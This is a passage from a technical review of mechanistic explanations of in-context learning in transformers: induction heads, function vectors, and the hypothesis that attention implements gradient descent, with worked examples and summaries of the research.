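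A more direct test is ablation, in which researchers disable a head in a trained model and measure what the model loses. Olsson and colleagues carried out more than 50,000 ablations and found that almost all in-context learning in the small attention-only models came from induction heads. Results were similar in small models with feed-forward layers but harder to interpret, since attention and feed-forward layers can produce an effect jointly. Ablating one head can also understate its importance if another head does the same job and compensates for the loss. In a six-layer model, disabling one induction head moved the score in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. The researchers had no ablations for the larger series, which included the 13-billion-parameter model.

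They graded their evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their argument for large models. They had only about 15 snapshots of each large model from its entire training, so events that happened at different times could appear simultaneous. A common cause could also explain the timing. Perhaps the phase change is when a model learns to combine heads from different layers, which would make induction heads and many other circuits possible. Large models have more heads, so they have more room for such circuits. Finally, the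 score could stay at 0.4 nats while the mechanism behind it changed. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, and reducing it by a further 0.4 nats is likely harder when it is already low.

After the phase change, the in-context learning score was about the same for every model, from two layers to 13 billion parameters. Large models predicted tokens better throughout the text, but they gained most of this advantage within the first ten tokens. But few-shot performance had improved greatly with size in Brown and colleagues' experiments. Even if induction heads produced the entire 0.4 nats, then, they might have little to do with few-shot learning.

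### How gradient descent builds the circuit

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied why training produces this circuit. They used a simplified transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Each training sequence listed item-label pairs and then repeated one of the items, and the model had to supply its label. The items and labels were new random vectors in every sequence, so the model could not succeed by memorizing pairs. This is meta-trained in-context learning, since the loss rewards only retrieval from the context.

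If the vectors have length $D$, the model has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 for $D = 64$. Muşat and colleagues proved that training moves the weights within a subspace of only 19 dimensions, whatever the value of $D$, so 19 numbers describe everything the model can learn on this task. The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating all the items leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the average gradient can't be biased toward any particular direction among them. The same holds for labels and positions. Training can therefore only scale 19 fixed patterns of weights up or down. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that every step uses the gradient averaged over all possible data.

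In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large, and together they form an induction circuit. The first makes each label attend to the item before it. The second makes the final item attend to the label that follows a matching item, and the third outputs that label. When the researchers trained only these three and held the rest at zero, the circuit formed in much the same way and slightly faster. Each part does little without the others, which may help explain why in-context learning appears abruptly.

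Muşat and colleagues also proved that, when only these three numbers can change, the time until the circuit emerges grows with the square of the context length, so twice as many pairs should take about four times as long. The heads start by spreading their attention evenly, so in a longer context the correct label makes up less of what they retrieve and gives a weaker signal. The exact rate may not carry over to language models, because ordinary text often repeats a phrase soon after its first use, however long the document, and its words are far from random vectors. But the result shows that gradient descent can find an induction circuit without help from other circuits, at least when the task requires one.

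### Function vectors

Induction heads are less obviously useful when the answer appears nowhere in the prompt. For example, a prompt might contain the pairs "hot -> cold" and "tall -> short" and end with "early ->". The answer is "late", so copying "cold" or "short" would not help. The model has to infer from the demonstrations that the task is to give the opposite, then apply this to a new word.

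Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a small set of heads that carry this kind of information. They started with prompts that a model completed correctly and recorded the average output $\bar{a}^t_h$ of each head $h$ at the last token, separately for each task $t$. They then shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer showed how inputs and outputs were related. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average for the task and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Averaging this effect over many tasks gives each head a causal score. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they selected the ten heads with the highest scores out of 448. The sum of these heads' average outputs is the function vector for the task:

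$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^t_h,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads.

Todd and colleagues tested the vector by adding it to the model's internal state about a third of the way through its layers, both for prompts with shuffled answers and for zero-shot prompts containing only the query. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English-to-French translation.

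| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with function vector | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers with function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly after ten proper demonstrations, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. Even without the vector, the models did better on shuffled prompts than on zero-shot prompts, likely because shuffled prompts still show the format and the kind of answer required. On 34 further tasks, the vector brought zero-shot accuracy to 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2.

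Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Given a prompt of the form 'The word "x" means', GPT-J produced the antonym of x 1.5% of the time. Adding the antonym vector raised this to 55.2%. The vector had much less effect when added in late layers, so it probably triggers computations in later layers that produce the answer, rather than containing the answer itself.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) independently reached a similar result in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They took the model's entire internal vector at the last arrow of a few-shot prompt, rather than selecting heads, and inserted it into a prompt without demonstrations. This raised Pythia 12B's accuracy at naming the last element of a list from 9% to 98%, compared with 100% for ordinary few-shot prompting. The method worked less well for naming the previous letter of the alphabet, where it reached 24%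 and few-shot prompting reached only 42%.

Both methods show that a single vector can be enough to make a model perform a task, which is stronger evidence than finding information about the task somewhere inside the model. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to rules supplied in the prompt. They changed the rule in a prompt, then injected the difference that the original rule had made to the model's internal state. Averaged over three models, this restored the original behaviour in 98% of cases. They also found that a model can represent a rule internally and still fail to follow it if the representation has too little influence on the tokens that matter.

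*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes naturally occurring task vectors as often weak and mixed with information about the particular query. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) applied Todd and colleagues' method to newer models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The main findings about where and when transferable task representations form held up, but the function vectors failed to trigger tasks in zero-shot prompts for Gemma 3. The extraction method may be at fault, but the high accuracies from 2023 don't apply to every later model.

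### Which heads matter for which kind of learning

Todd and colleagues found that the heads that make up function vectors attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations, as induction heads would. But some of these heads don't show this pattern on other text with repeated tokens.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention to repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score, based on Todd and colleagues' method. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The scores were still related, since the top heads on one usually ranked at around the 90th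 to 95th percentile on the other.

This correlation complicates ablation, because disabling induction heads may also disable heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the experiment twice. First, they disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads, starting with the highest scores on one measure, by replacing each head's output with its average. Then they repeated this but spared the top 2% of heads on the other measure. They tested few-shot accuracy with ten demonstrations per prompt on 19 tasks that they had not used to calculate the function-vector scores.

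In the first experiment, disabling function-vector heads did the most damage, but disabling induction heads still did more damage than disabling random heads. In the second, the effect of disabling induction heads nearly disappeared. In models with more than a billion parameters, it was no worse than disabling random heads, as long as the top function-vector heads were left intact. Disabling function-vector heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. The difference between the two groups of heads grew with model size, and in the smallest model their effects were similar.

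The results were different for the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads affected this measure more than disabling function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, disabling either group had no more effect than disabling random heads. Two differences between the studies may explain why Olsson and colleagues found strong results for small models. Their small models contained only attention layers, and Yin and Steinhardt did not disable induction heads that also scored highly as function-vector heads.

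The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads. Their score measures how much they help a model to answer few-shot prompts, whereas the induction score measures only where a head attends in random text. Heads selected for their effect on some few-shot tasks unsurprisingly matter for others too. The experiment also spared heads that scored high on both measures, and these may still work partly by induction. It does show that heads with a high induction score but not a high function-vector score are largely dispensable for few-shot tasks in the larger models, which contradicts the idea that such heads are the main mechanism.

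Induction heads may still be important during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end. Few-shot accuracy began to rise around when the induction heads appeared, then improved gradually. Many of the heads that later carried function vectors started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

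They consider two explanations. The first is that a model learns induction, the simpler mechanism, and some of its induction heads then develop into more effective function-vector heads. This fits the order of events, but some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. The second is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. If so, function-vector heads without any induction behaviour should matter little, yet disabling them greatly reduced accuracy. The first explanation therefore has more support, but the decisive experiment would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

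Induction heads help explain in-context learning when it is defined as lower loss on tokens later in the text, and the evidence is strongest for small models. Function-vector heads explain more of few-shot performance than induction heads do, at least in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of mesa-optimizers in their models, though whether pattern copying counts as optimization depends on the definition.

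Neither account explains how a model works out a task it doesn't already know. A model that has learned thousands of antonyms from its training text may need only a signal to use them, which a function vector can provide. But if the demonstrations are pairs of numbers from a function with newly chosen coefficients, the model can't have learned the answer in training. It has to estimate the coefficients from the examples, so its forward pass must contain some procedure for doing that.

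## How attention can carry out gradient descent

An attention layer without its softmax can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in its context. The step updates an implicit model, such as a set of regression coefficients, that exists only in the activations while the network processes the prompt. This account of in-context learning is called implicit gradient descent. An algebraic identity supports it, as do experiments with small transformers trained on regression problems, where researchers can calculate exactly what gradient descent would predict.

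### Regression from examples in the prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) studied meta-trained in-context learning in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by training a 9.5-million-parameter transformer on prompts that contained numbers instead of text. Each prompt listed inputs and outputs of a linear function, $x_1,\, w\cdot x_1,\, x_2,\, w\cdot x_2, \dots$, and the model had to predict each output from the pairs before it. Each input and the weight vector $w$ had 20 random components, and $w$ was new in every prompt.

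The researchers compared the model with ordinary least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples, or the shortest such weight vector if several fit equally well. Without noise, 20 examples are enough to determine the 20 weights, so least squares then has zero error. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

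Memorization can't explain the transformer's low error. The model saw 32 million weight vectors in training, but picking the best of them for each new prompt would leave an error of about 0.2. Copying from similar examples can't explain it either. In one test, each coordinate had the same sign in all the example inputs, while the query usually had a different pattern of signs. The transformer's error after 40 examples was still 0.004, far below that of a nearest-neighbour method.

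Garg and colleagues also trained separate models on harder families of functions. When only three of the 20 weights were nonzero, the transformer did better than least squares and about as well as Lasso, a method designed for such cases. On small decision trees, its error after 100 examples was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program. On functions computed by small neural networks, its error was 0.17, the same as that of a network trained on the same 100 examples with a variant of gradient descent. The procedure a transformer learns therefore depends on its training tasks, and it can do better than a standard algorithm that doesn't use what those tasks have in common.

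Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, tested which known algorithm a trained transformer most resembles. They used linear functions of eight variables. With fewer than eight examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data and different algorithms choose different ones, so the model's predictions can show which algorithm it resembles. They also fitted a linear function to the model's answers on new inputs to work out which weights it was implicitly using.

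On data without noise, a 16-layer transformer was closest to ordinary least squares. It was less like a single step of gradient descent, a single pass through the examples with one step for each, or ridge regression. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights to the squared error. If the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ is the vector of outputs, its solution is

$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

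where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary least squares. With noisy data and normally distributed weights, ridge regression with the right $\lambda$ is the Bayes-optimal method. Akyürek and colleagues report that the best-matching algorithm changed with the depth of the model and the noise in the data, and that large models came close to the Bayesian solution.

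A transformer whose predictions match least squares could still be using gradient descent, because gradient descent reaches the ordinary least squares solution if it starts with all weights at zero and takes enough sufficiently small steps. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out a gradient step on one example in a fixed number of layers. They proved the same for an update that adds one example to a ridge regression solution, though this needs much longer internal vectors because the network has to store a whole matrix. Both proofs show only that suitable weights exist. To show that training finds them, researchers needed a construction simple enough to compare with trained weights.

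### One attention step as one gradient step

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found one that needs only a single attention layer. Suppose the context holds $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and the implicit model predicts $Wx$ for an input $x$. Its squared-error loss on the examples is

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2.$$

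This is the inner loss, as opposed to the outer loss that trains the transformer. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $W$ by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,\nabla L(W) = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - W x_i)\,x_i^\top,$$

so each example contributes its current error multiplied by its input. If $W$ starts at zero, the errors are the outputs $y_i$ themselves. After one step, the prediction for a query $x_q$ is

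$$\Delta W\, x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

Linear self-attention, which has no softmax, computes $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q)$. If the keys are the inputs $x_i$, the values are the outputs $y_i$ and the query is $x_q$, then scaling the result by $\eta/N$ gives exactly the prediction above. The layer doesn't need to compute $\Delta W$, because $y_i(x_i^\top x_q)$, which attention computes, equals $(y_i x_i^\top)x_q$, which gradient descent computes.

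For example, take the pairs $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, which follow the rule $y = 2x$, and the query 3. With a step size of 0.2, attention gives

$$\frac{0.2}{2}\,(2 \cdot 1 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 2 \cdot 3) = 0.1\,(6 + 24) = 3.$$

At a weight of 0, the gradient is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(2 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 2) = -5$. One step of gradient descent changes the weight to $0.2 \times 5 = 1$, which also gives a prediction of 3 for the query.

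The correct answer is 6, so one step is not enough. A second layer can take another step if the first passes on the remaining errors. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each layer does this by subtracting the new prediction for each example from that example's output. After the first step, the outputs 2 and 4 become 1 and 2, and a second layer using these values adds $0.1\,(1 \cdot 1 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 2 \cdot 3) = 1.5$ to the prediction.

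| Layers | Implicit weight | Errors left on the two examples | Prediction for the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

With a step size of 0.4, the first layer already gives 6. But this step size is right only for inputs of this scale. If the examples were $(2, 4)$ and $(4, 8)$, the same step would take the weight from 0 to 8, far beyond the correct value of 2. The network stores the step size in its weights, so training has to find one that works well on average across the training tasks.

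The construction makes two assumptions that ordinary transformers don't meet. It leaves out the softmax, and it puts each input and its output in the same token, whereas a normal prompt presents them one after the other.

### What trained networks do

To test whether training produces this construction, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear self-attention on regression tasks, each with 10 examples and 10 input dimensions. They drew new tasks for every training step and repeated the training with five random seeds. They compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent, using the step size that worked best over 10,000 tasks.

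The trained and constructed layers had the same loss and agreed almost perfectly on 10,000 new tasks, both in their predictions and in how those predictions changed with the query. After a correction for scale, their weights also matched. A layer that used the average of the two sets of weights performed as well as either.

The trained layer also behaved like gradient descent outside the training distribution. When the researchers enlarged the inputs, both losses rose because the step size no longer suited the data. The researchers also reduced the size of the layer's updates by a quarter and applied it repeatedly. Its loss kept falling over 50 repetitions, as did that of gradient descent.

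This is unusually direct evidence, because it covers the weights as well as the behaviour. But such a simple layer has few other ways to solve the task. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma proved later in 2023 that one step of gradient descent is the best that one layer of linear self-attention can do on regression problems of this kind. The experiment therefore shows that training finds the best procedure available to the layer, but not that a network with more options would also learn gradient descent.

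The layers also needed varied training tasks to match gradient descent. Layers trained repeatedly on the same 128 tasks did not match it, while layers trained on more than about 2,000 tasks matched it almost perfectly.

The trained layer matched gradient descent less closely when von Oswald and colleagues restored the softmax. In the construction, an example whose input points away from the query has a negative match, so its output counts with the opposite sign. Softmax shares are always positive, so one head cannot do this. Two heads can approximate it by subtracting one set of shares from the other, and the trained weights showed this pattern. A two-headed softmax layer came much closer to gradient descent than a one-headed layer, but its loss was still higher than gradient descent's.

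Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer, which used softmax attention in every layer, also behaved somewhat like gradient descent with a fixed step size. Tripling the hidden function's weights raised the transformer's error after 40 examples from 0.0006 to 0.028, while tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58. Neither change would affect exact least squares. In gradient descent with a fixed step size, larger hidden weights only scale up the predictions, but larger inputs make each step too big. The similarity is only suggestive, because a network that approximates least squares in some other way could also fail on inputs larger than any it has seen.

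### Curvature correction in deeper networks

Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, because a step small enough for the sharpest direction makes little progress in the flattest. If the curvature is nine times as large in the sharpest direction as in the flattest, 80% of the error can remain after each step, even with the best fixed step size.

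Trained networks with several layers of linear self-attention did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found that they also transformed the inputs between steps:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\,x_j.$$

Here the columns of $X$ are the example inputs, so $XX^\top$ describes how much they vary in each direction, and $\gamma$ is a number stored in the weights. The transformation shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which changes a curvature of $\lambda$ into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.05$, for example, curvatures of 1 and 9 become about 0.9 and 2.7. Their ratio falls from 9 to 3, and about half of the error remains after the next step.

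The researchers call this method GD++. It matched trained networks with two and five layers far better than ordinary gradient descent did. For the five-layer network, they had to fit only ten numbers: a step size and a $\gamma$ for each layer.

The evidence from the weights was weaker for multi-layer networks than for a single layer. When both layers of a two-layer network shared the same weights, averaging the trained and constructed weights did not harm performance. In the five-layer network, where each layer had its own weights, averaging raised the loss. The deeper network may still carry out GD++ with its weights arranged in a way that the simple correction for scale can't handle, but it matches GD++ mainly in behaviour.

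Linear regression is also too limited to explain what large models can do. Von Oswald and colleagues addressed this by adding a feed-forward layer that transforms the inputs before attention fits a linear model to them, because a linear model can represent a curve if it has suitable features. On sine waves of varying height and phase, the trained network closely matched a second network whose attention layer was fixed to the constructed gradient step, so that only the feed-forward layer could learn.

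### Induction heads as gradient steps

In an ordinary prompt, inputs and outputs occupy separate positions, so an earlier layer has to combine each pair. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on such prompts and found that it came to match one step of gradient descent, not two. Just before its loss dropped to that level, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring token. This suggests that the first layer combines each input with its output and the second takes the gradient step. Training succeeded only if the first layer had a softmax, which makes it easier for attention to pick out a single position.

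An induction circuit starts in the same way, with an earlier head that marks each token with the one before it. The induction head itself can also count as a gradient step. Suppose every token in the vocabulary has its own coordinate, so that the vector for A has a 1 in A's place and zeros elsewhere. The implicit model $W$ is then a table of scores for which token follows which. If B has followed A twice and C has followed it once among $N$ pairs, one gradient step from an empty table gives

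$$\Delta W x_A = \frac{\eta}{N}\,(2x_B + x_C).$$

The step raises B's score twice as much as C's. An induction head that attends equally to every token after an earlier A does the same.

Describing an induction head as gradient descent adds little, because the same sum is also a count of past continuations. Von Oswald and colleagues note a similar ambiguity for any single layer that starts from zero. Such a layer predicts an average of the outputs weighted by similarity to the query, a method called kernel smoothing. Gradient descent differs from this only when a later layer uses the errors left by an earlier one. So evidence that implicit gradient descent is a distinct mechanism has to come from networks that take several steps.

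### Next-token prediction in dynamical systems

All the networks so far were trained directly on regression. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, tested whether next-token prediction leads to the same kind of procedure. Their tokens were vectors, and each sequence followed a linear dynamical system, in which a fixed matrix turns each state into the next:

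$$s_{t+1} = W^* s_t + \text{noise}.$$

The matrix $W^*$ was new in every sequence. A model that predicts well must estimate it from the states so far, and the natural way is to treat every past transition as a training example. The inner loss at time $t$ is then

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2,$$

where $\Phi$ is the implicit model's estimate of $W^*$. The prediction for the next token is $\Phi s_t$.

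This setup is closer to language modelling, because the sequences are not divided into questions and answers and the model has to predict every token. But the researchers chose new matrices for each sequence so that memorizing couldn't work, and predicting ordinary text doesn't require learning from context to the same extent. The experiment therefore lies between meta-trained and emergent in-context learning.

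To use past transitions as examples, the network has to combine each state with the one before it. Von Oswald and colleagues tested for this with linear probes, linear functions fitted to read a quantity from a network's activations. After training, a probe on the first layer's output could recover the previous state almost perfectly, but not states from further back. In another version of the task, the model received only five numbers at each step from a system with 15 hidden variables. Determining the state of such a system takes at least three observations, and the first layer accordingly kept information from several steps back.

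When the researchers supplied tokens that already contained both states, a single layer of linear attention learned almost exactly one gradient step on the inner loss. The procedure in deeper networks was more complicated. Stacking ordinary gradient steps works poorly in a next-token predictor, because each position can only use the tokens before it, so the updates at early positions rely on little data. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed a different method, in which most of the layers prepare the current state by approximating

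$$\left(S_{t-1}S_{t-1}^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\right)^{-1} s_t,$$

where the columns of $S_{t-1}$ are the past states and $1/\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. Given this vector, a single gradient step yields the ridge regression solution. Attention can't invert a matrix directly, but repeated multiplication and addition can approximate the result. To compute 1 divided by 0.5 in this way, for example, start with 1 and repeatedly halve the current value and add 1. This gives 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2.

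The researchers tested this account on standard transformers with softmax attention and feed-forward layers. Probes for both the prepared vector and the next token became more accurate at later layers and with longer contexts. As context length increased, the prediction errors of three- and seven-layer transformers also fell almost exactly as those of the proposed method did when run for three and seven steps. This match is more convincing because the researchers had tuned the method to predict as well as possible, not to imitate the transformers.

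The probes are weaker evidence. A probe can find a quantity that the network doesn't use, and any network that refines its prediction layer by layer would make the next token easier to read at later layers. The prepared vector is more specific evidence, but other methods of solving least squares would also produce a similar vector.

Looser induction heads work like a nearest-neighbour method, so they become inaccurate in a space with many dimensions, where even the most similar past state is usually quite different from the current one. Least squares avoids this problem if the context grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Von Oswald and colleagues also replaced individual softmax layers in a trained transformer with linear ones trained to imitate them. With enough dimensions, this barely affected performance, except in the first layer, so the later layers didn't depend on the sharp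 selection that an induction head needs.

### From dynamical systems to few-shot regression

The networks could also learn from demonstrations, although their training had contained none. The researchers gave them sequences of the form $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$, where each $y_i$ was a linear function of $x_i$ but the inputs were unrelated to one another. The networks' errors rose at first, then fell as the number of examples grew.

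The proposed mechanism explains the early rise in error. Because the first layer combines all neighbouring tokens, it also treats $y_1$ followed by $x_2$ as an example, so a prompt with $n$ demonstrations contains $n - 1$ false examples. Least squares gave a similar error curve when the researchers included the same false pairs. They then trained a separator token to place after each demonstration, without changing the network's weights, and this greatly reduced the error. These results are some of the best evidence in the paper because the mechanism explains a specific mistake that an ideal learner wouldn't make. Language models sometimes show a similar early rise in error, but theirs could have other causes.

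### The mesa-layer

If transformers use many layers to approximate least squares, a layer that solves it directly should save them the work. Von Oswald and colleagues built one and called it the mesa-layer. At each position, it finds the matrix $\Phi$ that best maps the keys so far to their values, with a penalty on large weights, and applies it to the current query:

$$\hat\Phi_t = \arg\min_\Phi\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t} \lVert v_{t'} - \Phi k_{t'} \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert \Phi \rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{output}_t = \hat\Phi_t\, q_t.$$

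For the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, this gives $\hat\Phi = 10/(5 + 1/\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the weight is 1.67 and the prediction for a query of 3 is 5. As $\lambda$ grows, the prediction approaches 6.

The layer updates its solution with each new token, so it doesn't have to start again or keep all the earlier tokens in memory. But it has to process positions in order during training, whereas ordinary attention handles them all at once.

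On the dynamical systems, a model with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer did better than every other model in the study, including softmax transformers with seven layers. Deeper softmax transformers came closer to the two-layer model's performance. One would expect both results if the deeper transformers were approximating least squares.

The results on ordinary text were less clear. Von Oswald and colleagues trained small models on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. Every model had softmax attention in its first layer. Models with mesa-layers in the remaining layers predicted text better than models with linear attention there. With two layers, they roughly matched models that used softmax attention throughout, but with four layers they did worse. These 2023 results are preliminary, and the researchers say they are not enough to conclude that standard language models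 carry out this kind of optimization. A layer designed for least squares may be useful for text even if ordinary attention does something else.

### When training reaches gradient descent

Most of this evidence comes from experiments, which can't establish how general the result is. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024), Zheng, Huang and colleagues proved that, under a certain condition on the data, a single layer of linear attention trained to predict a linear dynamical system learns to perform one step of gradient descent on the inner least-squares loss. Without that condition, the trained layer generally does not perform ordinary gradient descent. Even when it does, it recovers the true dynamics only if the data meet a stricter requirement.

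These conditions matter because the best procedure depends on the data. Suppose the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others throughout training. A layer can then do better by replacing the single step size with a matrix $A$, which it stores in its key and query weights:

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, x_i^\top A\, x_q.$$

This is preconditioned gradient descent, which reduces to ordinary gradient descent when $A = \eta I$. Otherwise, it can take larger steps in flatter directions. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) that the best weights for a single linear attention layer carry out one such step. Their matrix depends on the training tasks as a whole and is the same for every prompt, whereas GD++ also adjusts to the inputs in the current context.

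### Second-order and kernel methods

Fu, Chen and colleagues argued in *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning* (2023) that trained transformers are too fast for gradient descent. Second-order methods use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Iterative Newton, the one they studied, repeatedly improves an estimate of the inverse matrix in the least-squares solution. In the example with two pairs, the average squared input is 2.5, so the method has to find $1/2.5 = 0.4$. It improves an estimate $m$ by

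$$m \leftarrow 2m - 2.5\,m^2,$$

and the implicit weight is $5m$, since the average product of input and output is 5. Starting from $m = 0.2$, the predictions for the query are 3, 4.5, 5.63 and 5.98. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.63. The relative error of Iterative Newton is squared at every step, while that of gradient descent is only halved.

Fu and colleagues compared these sequences with the predictions read from successive layers of a transformer trained on linear regression. The predictions improved across layers at about the same rate as Iterative Newton, and gradient descent would have needed exponentially more steps to match them. Transformers also did well when the curvature differed greatly between directions, which slows gradient descent but has much less effect on Newton's method.

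This counts against ordinary gradient descent in deep networks, but less clearly against the later account by von Oswald and colleagues. On a squared-error loss, a gradient step preconditioned with the exact inverse of the curvature is a Newton step, which reaches the least-squares solution in one step. Their method approximates that inverse over several layers before taking the gradient step. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how the network approximates the inverse and how quickly the approximation improves. Comparing predictions alone may not settle this, because two methods that converge quickly soon give nearly the same answers.

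Kernel methods offer a way to keep the softmax, which most of these constructions leave out. They replace the product $x_i \cdot x_q$ with a more general measure of similarity $\kappa(x_i, x_q)$, such as the exponential of that product, which is what the softmax computes before it normalizes the shares. Gradient descent can then act on a whole function $f$ instead of a list of weights:

$$f(x_q) \leftarrow f(x_q) + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)\,\kappa(x_i, x_q).$$

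Each step still corrects the errors left by the last one, and $f$ can be nonlinear even if the network has no feed-forward layer to transform the inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues' first paper already used a version of this idea in which feed-forward layers supply the features that define $\kappa$. This flexibility makes the hypothesis harder to test. With a sharply peaked $\kappa$, the first step from $f = 0$ is close to the similarity matching of an induction head, and with $\kappa(x_i, x_q) = x_i \cdot x_q$ it is the linear construction again. Researchers testing pretrained language models therefore have to specify the inner loss, the measure of similarity and the number of steps in advance, because if they chose them afterwards they could describe many different computations as gradient descent.

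## Whether pretrained language models use gradient descent in context

Small transformers trained on regression can carry out gradient descent in context, but the evidence that language models trained on text do the same is much weaker. The main tests compare few-shot prompting with fine-tuning in models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, and find modest similarities and some large differences. More recent work proves that a prompt has the same effect as a change to the model's weights, but the proof covers every prompt, including prompts that make the model's answers worse.

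### Three claims about gradient descent

The statement that transformers learn in context by gradient descent can mean three things:

1. Some choice of weights makes a transformer perform gradient descent on the examples in its context.
2. Training on regression problems finds such weights.
3. Models trained on ordinary text perform gradient descent when they see demonstrations of ordinary tasks, such as translation or classification.

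The linear-attention construction proves that weights implementing gradient descent exist, and von Oswald and colleagues' trained networks show that training on regression can produce them, at least in small models. Neither result shows whether pretrained language models use gradient descent in context.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, similarly distinguish two hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, there are weights that make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that this equivalence holds in any pretrained model and on any well-defined task. Shen et al. argue that the regression experiments support only the first, because those experiments used meta-trained networks. They also concede that the second may be too strong, and that a more reasonable hypothesis might cover only certain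 tasks or numbers of demonstrations.

"Gradient descent" has two meanings in this debate, as Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) point out in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*. In the regression experiments, the steps update a small implicit model with a simple gradient. Others compare in-context learning with gradient steps on the transformer itself, where the gradients run through every layer. Deutch and colleagues call this second meaning the strong correspondence. Evidence against the strong correspondence doesn't rule out gradient descent on a small implicit model.

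### Demonstrations as implicit fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued for the strong correspondence. They started from an attention head without its softmax, whose output for a query vector $q$ splits into a part from the query text and a part from the demonstrations:

$$\mathrm{output} \approx \Bigl(W_0 + \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top\Bigr)\, q.$$

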